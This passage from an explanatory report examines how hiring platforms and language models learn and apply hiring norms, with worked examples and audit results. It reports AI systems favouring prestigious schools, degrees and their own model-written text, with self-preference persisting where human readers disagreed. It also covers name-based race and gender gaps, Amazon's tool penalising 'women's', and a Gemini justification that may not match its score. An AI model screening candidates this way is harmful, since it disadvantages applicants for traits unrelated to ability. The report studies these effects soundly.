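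Now let the platform use the scores. Recruiters still send 180 messages per round, but the platform shows them the two groups in proportion to the predicted probabilities, which is 2 to 1. Among the people they see, recruiters go on favouring the famous employer by 2 to 1. The two effects multiply to 4 to 1, and the next model learns from the result:

| Round | Messages to members with the famous employer | Messages to the rest | Positive labels | Learned bonus |
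|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 3.6% and 1.8% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 144 | 36 | 4.3% and 1.1% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 160 | 20 | 4.8% and 0.6% | 2.12 |

By the third round, members with the famous employer get eight times as many messages as the others, although the recruiters' preference has not changed. The bonus can also persist after the preference disappears. If recruiters messaged the people they saw regardless of employer after the first round, the platform would still show the two groups at a ratio of 2 to 1. Messages would again split 120 to 60, and the model would learn the same bonus of 0.71 in each round.

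The numbers are invented, and a real platform uses many features and doesn't show people in strict proportion to their scores. But LinkedIn's engineers recognise the mechanism. Shangguan and colleagues write that their click data reflects the bias of whichever retrieval system was running when the clicks were recorded.

To stop the loop, a platform has to separate what users chose from what it showed them. It could show some profiles at random and train on the responses to those. In the example, this would hold the bonus at 0.71, because random display removes the platform's contribution but not the recruiters'. PAIR compares clicked profiles with ignored ones from the same screen. This avoids penalising people the user never saw, but, as with random display, the label still reflects whatever made the user prefer one profile to another.

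A platform can also estimate how much a high position in a list helps a result get clicks. Borisyuk and colleagues predict the chance of a response separately for each of the top 25 positions. Adding these estimates to their job-search model raised its AUC for clicks from 0.67 to 0.71, so clicks depend on position as well as on the job. LinkedIn uses the estimates to predict clicks better, but engineers could also use them to discount clicks that a result got because of its position.

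Training only on people who received a message removes the bonus in the example because both groups answer at the same rate. In practice, recruiters might write to people from unknown firms only when their profiles are outstanding, and those people might answer more or less often than others. To learn who is good at the work, the platform would need evidence beyond messages and replies, such as work samples or later job performance.

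### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case of a model that learned hiring norms from past records comes from an employer, not a networking platform. In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Work began in 2014, and by 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

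Amazon's developers trained their models on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. According to Reuters, the system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

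This account comes mainly from five anonymous people who knew the project. They said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The Reuters report does not identify any applicant who lost a job because of the tool. People who say that an AI rejected women at Amazon are claiming more than Reuters found.

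Amazon never published the models or the data, so the training label and the size of the penalty for the word "women's" are unknown. The usual explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, is incomplete. If the label was whether Amazon hired the applicant, and Amazon hired women and men at the same rate, training on ten men for every woman would not by itself teach a model to penalize the word. A penalty would arise if applicants with that word on their résumés had succeeded less often, or if the models scored people by their resemblance to past applicants or employees, who were mostly men. Which of these happened is not publicly known.

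### A written relevance policy

LinkedIn's job and people search now relies partly on written rules instead of user behaviour. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that defines a good search result, along with a few hundred examples that product experts have graded. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose language model, applies the policy to new cases. It grades each attribute of a result, such as title or location, usually from 0 to 4, and a formula combines the grades. Results with a final grade of 0 or 1 are bad enough to suppress.

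In one example, a search for "Admin Assistant" jobs in New York returned a post for a mail handler, which the model gave a final grade of 0. It gave the role a 1 because sorting mail has little in common with office administration, and the location a 0 because the description placed the job in Florida, although the heading listed New York.

The policy has changed as the experts argued over it. They first compared job titles by their wording, but switched to comparing responsibilities because the same title can cover different work and different titles can cover the same work. They also disagreed about seniority until they examined how careers are built. The policy now treats a staff engineer's post as a better match than an engineering manager's for someone who searches for "senior software engineer". The experts also found that job seekers rule out jobs that would be a step down, and revised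 the policy to reflect this. This written hiring norm probably suits most people who search, but a senior engineer who wants a less demanding job may have to search for it by title.

People can inspect and dispute a written norm, which is hard to do with a bonus hidden in click data. The policy also helps detect failures that don't show up in clicks. During one fault, the share of poor matches in the top ten rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications barely changed.

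Users' behaviour still affects the final ranking, however. Borisyuk and colleagues train the ranker on both the relevance grades and the predictions of a model trained on logs of clicks, applications, follows and messages. In people search, the two kinds of label measure very different things. A model trained only on relevance grades had an AUC of 0.49 for predicting whom a searcher would follow and 0.51 for whom they would message, no better than chance. This may be partly because the searchers saw only results that were already fairly relevant. A model trained on behaviour did far better, and improved further when given information about the searcher and about network ties, such as shared connections. The retrieval stage also considers a profile's popularity. Someone who fits a query exactly can therefore rank below a person with more profile visitors and closer ties to the searcher.

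### What a student model inherits

Running o3 on every search would cost too much, so LinkedIn uses distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's answers. Le and colleagues had o3 grade 312,000 examples and trained a student with 8 billion parameters on those grades. LinkedIn then uses the student's grades to train the much smaller ranker that members use, partly through an intermediate model.

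Le and colleagues measured agreement at each step with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For people search, the experts agreed with each other at 0.83. The teacher agreed with the experts at 0.77 and the student did at 0.73, while student and teacher agreed at 0.81. The student therefore agreed more with its teacher than with the experts whose judgment it is supposed to reproduce. They point out that a teacher's agreement with people limits its student's.

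The same process can pass on a hiring norm that neither the policy nor the prompt mentions. Suppose a teacher model gives equally suitable candidates an average grade of 3.5 if they have worked for a famous firm and 3.0 if they haven't. Because the student model is trained only to match these grades, its loss is smallest when it reproduces the half-point difference.

A student model can also learn a teacher model's small preferences. Borisyuk and colleagues found that a student ranked results better when it learned from probabilities instead of fixed categories. If a teacher gives two similar candidates probabilities of 0.58 and 0.62, both would get the same yes-or-no label, but a student that learns from the probabilities will reproduce the difference.

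A platform's ranking model could therefore learn a general-purpose model's hiring norms through distillation, even if no recruiter had acted on them. The published agreement figures can't show whether this has happened at LinkedIn, because they are averages and would barely change if a small group of candidates received an extra half grade. The narrow task may provide some protection, since prestige has less room to influence a teacher model that checks a location or compares responsibilities than one that decides whether somebody is a strong candidate.

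The model also influenced the experts' grades. When o3's grade differed from an expert's, the experts looked again, often found that o3's grade reflected something they had missed in a long profile, and corrected their own grades. This first round of corrections raised agreement from 0.67 to 0.71, so part of the improvement came from experts moving their grades closer to the model's. The corrections may well have been right, but experts who review only the cases where their grades differ from the model's won't find the errors they share with it.

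Another LinkedIn system uses a model's judgments as facts about members. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labeller that decides whether a member's profile supports each entry in a catalogue of skills, experience, education and licences. A profile that reads "Registered nurse; five years in intensive care" would get a yes for a nursing licence. LinkedIn stores the answers, and its matching and ranking systems reuse them, so one wrong answer can affect a member in many places.

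The older version of the labeller answered several questions at once, and its answers could change with the order of the questions. The new version scores each qualification separately, and reordering changes at most 0.01% of its decisions. Its answers can still be wrong. For example, if a nurse holds a licence but nothing on her profile suggests it, the labeller could consistently mark her as not having one. LinkedIn does not verify the qualifications independently, and the paper leaves out how the company produced the reference answers that the labeller learned from.

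The job site Indeed has gone further in replacing data on user behaviour with a model's ratings. One of its products, which finds candidates for recruiters, has too little traffic for a model to learn from clicks. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rate how well each person met the employer's requirements and how well the job suited the person. A fixed rule combined the two ratings into a label from 1 to 5. Where real outcomes existed, they took precedence over the model's ratings.

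The engineers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 200,000 such pairs. The model predicts a probability for each grade, and the candidate's score is the average grade weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the probabilities for grades 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 3.5.

Wang and colleagues explain that so few examples are enough only because the pretrained model already has the general knowledge the task requires. Any hiring norms it picked up in pretraining come with that knowledge. The choice of base model matters, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 10% to 32% higher than Qwen on the ranking measures after training on the same 50,000 pairs.

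The deployed ranker put two candidates in the right order 88% of the time when their labels were 5 and 1, but about 61% to 64% of the time when the labels were one grade apart. A small scoring bonus for a school or employer would affect the ranking most in these close cases.

In a live test against Indeed's older formula, the share of poor matches shown to employers fell by 27%, as graded by a model. The share of reviewed candidates that employers kept rose by 7% in relative terms. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the second result because it comes from employers' decisions, not from the labelling model. It is good evidence that employers liked the new lists better, but employers who favour candidates from famous firms would also keep more candidates from a ranker that had learned the same preference.

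## What language models reward in a candidate

When a platform trains its ranker on a general-purpose model's grades, the ranker learns that model's preferences. Researchers have measured some of these preferences by inventing candidates and asking models to score them. When a model scores people one at a time, degrees, well-known schools and large employers raise the score slightly, while experience and a track record raise it far more.

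### Recovering the weights

In the experiment at the freelance marketplace Malt, Gemini scored synthetic profiles from a full factorial design, which includes every combination of attribute values. Half of the profiles have a master's degree and half a bachelor's, and both halves have the same mix of skills, experience, prices and names. The difference between their average scores is the implicit weight of the degree.

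Hoffmann and colleagues recovered all the weights at once by fitting a linear regression to Gemini's scores:

score = α + Σ β*ₖxₖ* + Σ β*ₙmₙ* + ε

Each *x* is a feature of the freelancer, such as a degree, and each *m* records how well the freelancer matches the client's brief, for example on skills. The brief asks for a full-stack developer with at least five years' experience for €400 a day. The βs are the implicit weights, and ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The constant α is the score of an ideal candidate, who is a man with a European name, a master's degree, exactly the right skills and experience, a strong record on the platform and a past job at a large company in the client's industry.

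| Difference between candidates | Effect on the score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Only one completed project on the platform | −0.56 |
| Wants to work remotely when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
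| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Experience at a large firm instead of a small one | +0.04 |
| Experience in the client's industry instead of another | +0.05 |
| More experience than the client asked for | +0.07 |

One penalty in the study, 0.026 points or 0.31%, implies that the ideal candidate scores about 8.4. Suppose Anne matches the ideal except that she has just joined the platform. She scores 8.4 − 1.2 = 7.2. Paul has a strong platform record, but he has only a bachelor's degree, comes from a small firm in another industry and knows a closely related framework instead of the right one. He scores 8.4 − 0.06 − 0.04 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 7.95 and ranks above her. Anne's better degree and employer are worth 0.15 points, an eighth of what she loses by being new. If Paul had one year of experience instead of five, he would drop to 5.7.

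Adding up weights like this approximates the scores Gemini assigned to freelancers well, although nobody gave it a points table. The sum accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible statistical model, which allows attributes to affect each other, accounts for 93%.

The weights change with the job, however. Gemini penalized inexperience more when the client was a large firm, and gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation when the work was remote. Skills counted for much more in a second occupation, writing web copy for search engines, than they did for developers. Hoffmann and colleagues list attribute values that would combine into 21,600 profiles but report only 10,800, so the design may leave out some combinations. If two attributes partly varied together, their weights would be less certain.

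### Asking for too little money

When a client offered €400, Gemini gave lower scores to freelancers who asked for €500, which makes sense because they are more expensive, but also to those who asked for less than €400. Asking for €300 lowered a freelancer's score by about half a point, more than knowing a related framework instead of the right one did.

Gemini justified one score by writing that the freelancer's "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". Buyers who can't observe quality sometimes treat a low price as a bad sign, but these profiles state the freelancer's years of experience, so Gemini didn't need to guess from the price. The explanation may also have little to do with the score, because the prompt told Gemini to write the score before the justification.

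Another possible explanation is the prompt's wording. It asked for the probability of hiring, so Gemini may have been predicting that clients avoid cheap freelancers, regardless of how it would have rated their ability. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people may charge little because they need money urgently or as a deliberate strategy. In those cases, the penalty hurts the freelancer and steers the client away from a bargain.

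### How names change the weights

On average, names made almost no difference to the developers' scores. Female names added 0.002 points and Arabic names 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. Hoffmann and colleagues added interaction terms to the regression to see whether names changed the weights of other attributes. Such a term measures, for example, how much more or less inexperience lowers a man's score if his name is Arabic.

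When both men matched the brief perfectly, Gemini scored the man with an Arabic name 0.026 points below the man with a European name. If neither had a record on the platform, the gap grew by 0.068 points, to 0.094. If instead both had too little experience, Gemini lowered the score of the man with the Arabic name by 0.071 points less, which put him 0.045 ahead. These differences largely cancel out in the average, so an audit that reports only average scores would miss them.

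Gemini penalised women more than men for asking too little and for coming from another industry. It penalised women less than men for asking too much, for having a bachelor's degree and for lacking experience. All these effects are small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points, so they would matter mainly between candidates with similar scores.

Recruiters choosing from a list often face closely matched candidates. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three freelancers side by side, skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and platform reputation lost importance, while names, degrees and former employers gained some.

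*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) found a similar contrast, outside hiring, between judging people one at a time and choosing among them. The experiment had five models play a professor whom other researchers ask for articles, data or a CV. The models approved every request that came alone. They showed preferences only when they had to pick one person, and most models then favoured PhD candidates over tenured professors.

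### The name of the school

The Malt experiment compares levels of degree, while Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) varied the school in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. They took 400 real pairs of a job description and a résumé, ten for each of 40 occupations, and made 80 versions of each pair with different names and schools. Twelve models rated how well the résumé in each version fitted the job on a scale from 1 to 10, for a total of 384,000 judgments. The schools were Ivy League universities such as Harvard, historically Black colleges such as Howard, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and less famous institutions such as Eastern Michigan University.

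Iso and colleagues concluded that newer models had largely stopped responding to names but still responded to schools. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the school affected ratings in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in Llama 3. The 40% is the share of occupations in which the researchers detected any effect, while the Malt weights are effect sizes in points. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the tiny weight of a degree at Malt.

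They detected effects with L1 regularisation, a form of regression that chooses its coefficients to minimise

Σ(score − prediction)² + λ Σ|β|

The second term penalizes every coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If including an attribute improves the predictions by less than the penalty it adds, its coefficient becomes exactly zero. Iso and colleagues treated any nonzero coefficient as a sign of influence, so a very small effect counted as much as a large one.

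The surviving coefficients for Llama 3.1 are small. Averaged over groups of occupations, they range from −0.034 to +0.031 points for graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges, compared with Ivy League graduates. Effects in a single occupation could be larger, since positive and negative effects cancel out in an average. Still, a model can respond to schools in 40% of occupations, but only by a few hundredths of a point.

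School effects also did not outlast name effects in every model. For GPT-4o, all but one of the published school coefficients are zero, and the exception is 0.01. Women's colleges and historically Black colleges signal sex and race, so comparing them with Harvard doesn't isolate the effect of prestige. The researchers' list of men's names includes some women's names, such as Lucía and Blanca, which would make gender effects harder to find.

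Iso and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) reports an experiment that separates a school's prestige from its country. It used four universities: MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State in Massachusetts and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. MIT and UNAM are prestigious, while MIT and Framingham State are in a rich country. The prestige effect is the average score for MIT and UNAM minus the average for the other two. The country effect compares the two American universities with the two Latin American ones.

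In hiring tasks for research scientists, a prestigious university raised a candidate's score by an average of 0.16 points out of 10 across four small models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a university in a rich country raised it by 0.19. Both effects were statistically significant. When prestige and country were compared directly across all tasks, UNAM, a prestigious university in Mexico, scored 0.06 points above Framingham State, a less prestigious one in the United States, but this difference was not statistically significant.

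Newer models still reward having a degree at all. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, to rate applicants for an operations manager job. Every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, all the essential skills and three years of strong performance ratings, but an undergraduate degree added an average of 2.13 points out of 100. The effect was positive in all 18 models and statistically significant in 16.

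In Chupilkin's study, having a degree rather than none raised a candidate's rating by the equivalent of 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. That is more than three times what a master's added at Malt, though the Malt comparison was with a bachelor's, not with having no degree. Chupilkin's ratings averaged 94.7 out of 100, and about one in seven was the maximum, so there was little room for a degree to raise the score further.

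Whether a two-point difference matters depends on the employer's cut-off. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four models as résumé screeners, found that the score that best separated the models' yes and no recommendations ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. A model could also change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation. An applicant rated 94 would pass at any of those cut-offs with or without a degree, but a degree could decide whether an applicant rated 72 passes.

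There is less evidence on famous employers. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the size of a freelancer's former employer, and one of the large firms they used is the insurer AXA. The 0.04-point bonus may be a poor guide to how a model would treat a former employee of OpenAI or Goldman Sachs.

A study of peer review offers supporting evidence, though judging a manuscript differs from judging a job candidate. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini identical manuscripts attributed to invented authors from Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. The model gave lower quality scores to papers from the less prestigious universities in all three scientific fields tested. The effect on recommendations to reject a paper was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

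### Gaps, parental leave and unusual careers

*BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well as one without, and also with the opposite statement. All ten leaned towards the candidate with the gap, GPT-5.2 most strongly and DeepSeek V3.2 least. But a model that endorses the general statement may still score a résumé lower for having a gap, just as a recruiter can sincerely oppose a bias and still act on it.

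The norm against employment gaps is familiar enough to appear in tests of the models. Chupilkin's prompt lists "no unexplained employment gaps" among the applicant's merits, next to skills and performance ratings. Because every applicant had this merit, the experiment can't show how a gap would have affected the results.

Parental leave is harder to study than other gaps because an applicant who names the reason also discloses that they are a parent, and often suggests their sex, while one who leaves it out has an unexplained gap. *BiasLab* cites a study by Stewart that found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers who returned to work after an interruption. The study is about human employers, but it gives some idea of what models could have absorbed from text about careers.

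Even if a model doesn't penalise a career gap itself, it may also disadvantage people who took time off. A developer who spent four of the past five years caring for a child has one year of recent experience. If a client asks for five years and the profile counts only that one, the Malt weights take off 2.25 points for the four missing years. If the same developer has five years of work on either side of the break, the experience penalty disappears. Experience worked almost like an entry requirement at Malt, since having four years more than the client asked for added only 0.07 points.

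Software that compares only skills and job titles can avoid some of these penalties. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a matching system that ignores employment dates and the names of employers and schools, so it cannot penalise an employment gap or an obscure college. Someone who has changed careers also has more experiences that could match a job. The recruiter still sees the full CV afterwards and can apply the same penalties.

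### Signs of money

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for class effects inside three small open models from Google and Meta. They recorded the models' activations for sentences that claim expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences by novices. They subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a direction, then measured how far along it the activations for other prompts lay.

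This direction affects the model's hiring recommendations. When the researchers pushed the activations of Gemma-2-2B towards expertise while it judged 111 résumés for an IT job, it recommended hiring 75% of the candidates, up from 50%. Pushing them the other way reduced the rate to 25%.

In a separate test, users asked professional questions and mentioned that they had a high or low income. Income changed both the expertise measure and the complexity of the models' answers. But richer users didn't always score higher, and with the larger Gemma model, low-income users scored high on expertise. The income test also involved no hiring decisions. Together, the experiments show one way class could affect hiring, but not that it does.

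Two experiments on university places, neither of which tested hiring, suggest that the direction of a class effect depends on the task. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked models to recommend universities to people of different economic classes, and Mistral's suggestions scored 41% lower on reputation for low-class profiles than for high-class ones. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) asked models to decide on college applications, and they often cited disadvantage as a reason to forgive a weaker academic record. A model may therefore help a poor applicant when it treats the task as one where disadvantage counts in their favour, but steer the same person towards less ambitious options in other tasks.

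### Applications that a language model wrote

Models also reward a style of writing, often their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, removed the summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new one from the rest. A model then received both summaries in random order and chose the stronger. Both described the same person, so a preference could only come from how the summary presented that person.

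Most of the models chose the summary they had written much more often than the human's. Among the larger models, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% after controls for length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Each figure is a difference between two probabilities, so 82% for GPT-4o means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%.

To test whether the models preferred their own summaries simply because they were better, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Even where these people preferred the human's summary, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries. The advantage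 was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting.

Much of this "self-preference" may be a preference for model-written text in general. Among the larger models, the preference for their own text was generally much weaker against another model's text than against a human's, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own more often than not.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when every applicant uses a model. Eleven models wrote 5,500 cover letters for real CVs, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When judged by the letter alone, candidates scored 0.45 points above their own average with a letter from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.53 points below it with one from a small Llama model that runs on a laptop. Applicants who can't pay for a better model are therefore at a disadvantage.

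These differences shrank once the evaluators could also see the CV. The best writer's advantage fell to 0.12 points, while strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates still lost their place to weaker ones because of who wrote the letter. In their main test, Xu and colleagues showed the evaluators only summaries, so their large percentages probably overstate the effect when an employer gives the model the whole application.

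The preference seems to depend on ordinary features of the text. Pagan and colleagues traced most of it to how closely a letter followed the job advertisement and how readable it was, and found little sign of a hidden fingerprint beyond these. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found a broader weakness in six open models, whose decisions changed with a résumé's wording, structure and polish even though the evidence of competence stayed the same.

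In Spence's terms, a well-written application used to be a useful signal because good applicants found it easier to produce. Language models have made writing one easy for everyone. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that once written applications lost their value as signals, high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. Employers who learn less from the writing may rely more on degrees and former employers, which applicants can't produce quickly.

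### When prestige is real information

A model's bonus for MIT graduates is justified only if they tend to do better in the particular job than people whose applications are otherwise the same, and only if the bonus is about as large as that difference. A recruiter might argue that the preference isn't a bias, since MIT admits able people and teaches them well. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either condition is met.

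Suppose graduates of a famous school perform at 6 on average and other applicants at 5, and one applicant from each group scores 7 on a work-sample test. If the test's errors vary as much as ability does within each group, the best estimate of each person's ability is halfway between their test score and their group's average. That gives 6.5 and 6, so the famous school should add half a point. If the test is reliable enough to get 90% of the weight, the estimates are 6.9 and 6.8, and the school should add only 0.1.

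An evaluator that uses prestige sensibly should rely on it less as direct evidence improves. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's results are consistent with this. Candidates from MIT scored 0.53 points above those from Guayaquil when they had published in a small journal, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, but 0.15 points above when they had published in *Nature*. However, *Nature* is also a prestigious name, and the MIT candidates may have had less room to rise because their scores were already close to the models' usual maximum.

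The Malt results, however, suggest that Gemini did not use a freelancer's degree as a substitute for missing evidence. If it had, the degree should have mattered most for freelancers with little else to show. Instead, a bachelor's degree lowered the score by nearly 0.10 points compared with a master's among freelancers who matched the brief perfectly, but by only about 0.03 among those with too little experience.

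Chupilkin's results are also hard to explain as sensible guesses about ability based on a degree. The applicants already had strong performance ratings in relevant work, so a degree should have added very little. The same models gave degree holders 1.5 extra points on loan applications and 1.2 on applications to rent a flat, with income and credit score held fixed. A degree might predict future earnings, but the models also seem to favor graduates regardless of the task.

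A model can be right to favor a trait but give it too much or too little weight. Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model write CVs for their invented academics and compared them with national statistics. The CVs exaggerated some real differences between prestigious and less prestigious universities and reversed the pattern for tenure. A model that relied on these patterns would misjudge people even if it applied them consistently. This evidence also comes from academia, and a model might be more accurate about software developers than about professors.

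For ordinary jobs, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies measure whether models' screening decisions are valid. Researchers lack a large set of résumés whose correct ranking is known and which the models haven't seen in training. *BiasLab* found no published study that directly compares how people with and without career gaps perform once hired, so there is no direct support for penalizing candidates with gaps or for the confidence models state in them.

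The preference for model-written summaries is easier to call an error, at least where the models' choices differed from those of human readers, because both versions described the same candidate. To test whether schools and degrees predict performance, an employer with good performance records could compare employees who had the same skills and experience when they applied but had attended different schools. But this comparison would include only people the employer had hired. If it had demanded more of applicants from unknown schools, those it hired would be unusually good, and the comparison would make famous schools look less informative than they are.

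## How race and gender cues change language models' decisions

An employer can learn almost nothing about an applicant's ability from a first name, and the law forbids employers to act on what the name suggests about race or sex. Many researchers have therefore swapped the names on résumés and compared language models' decisions, but their results conflict. Some found that models prefer White applicants and men, while others found that they prefer women and Black applicants. Most newer models lean slightly towards women and Black applicants when they decide whom to advance. The older results vary, partly because the audits gave the models different tasks.

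### Embedding models and White-associated names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early and much-cited audit, tested the retrieval stage of résumé screening with 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 different first names, all with the surname Williams, on copies of the résumés and had three embedding models find the résumés most similar to each job description. The models retrieved copies with White-associated names significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and copies with Black-associated names significantly more often in 8.6%. They favoured women's names in only 11.1% of tests, and in some comparisons they favoured another group over Black men every time.

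The 85.1% is a share of tests. A test counts towards it whenever the difference is statistically significant, even if small, so the figure doesn't mean that a White applicant beats a Black one 85% of the time.

Some of the effect may come from how common the names are. Embedding models treat rare words differently from common ones, and distinctively Black names are rarer in text. When Wilson and Caliskan matched the names for frequency in a different way, the models could favour a different group in most tests. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

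All three models are based on Mistral 7B, an open language model. LinkedIn's STAR encoder is also a version of Mistral, but LinkedIn trained it further on job applications, so it may treat names differently than these models do.

### Fourteen models and one question

Gao and colleagues tested chat models. They matched about 6,000 entry-level US job postings to the companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, and wrote four pairs of profiles for each posting. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no when asked whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

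The table shows gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model advanced White-named applicants or men more often. An asterisk marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Share advanced in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
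| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
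| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-named applicants and men. None of the later models did so to a significant degree. Nine of the thirteen favoured Black-named applicants, although the gaps for Gemini and Grok could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

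The researchers checked each gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 race pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the White-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12%. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

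χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is very unlikely to be an accident.

For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts are 871 and 904, and the statistic is 32² ÷ 1,775, or about 0.6. Its answer differed within more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo's did, but the differences favoured each group about equally often, so the model shows no racial gap. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs, which can occur even at the settings Gao and colleagues used to suppress it. Others may be reactions to particular names. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, though neither name was meant to suggest a different race or sex. An applicant can therefore lose a place because of a name even when the group averages are equal.

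Because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone, its adverse impact ratio is about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. The share of applicants a model advances can also vary widely between similar tests. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the researchers built the profiles in much the same way. Small differences between models in the table therefore deserve little weight.

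### Other audits of GPT-3.5

The reversal between 2023 and later models depends on a single older model, and other researchers have reached different conclusions about GPT-3.5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

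These small differences on a 100-point scale could still change who passes a cut-off, because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. An average gain of 0.38 points could mean that about one résumé in 13 gained five points. If employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

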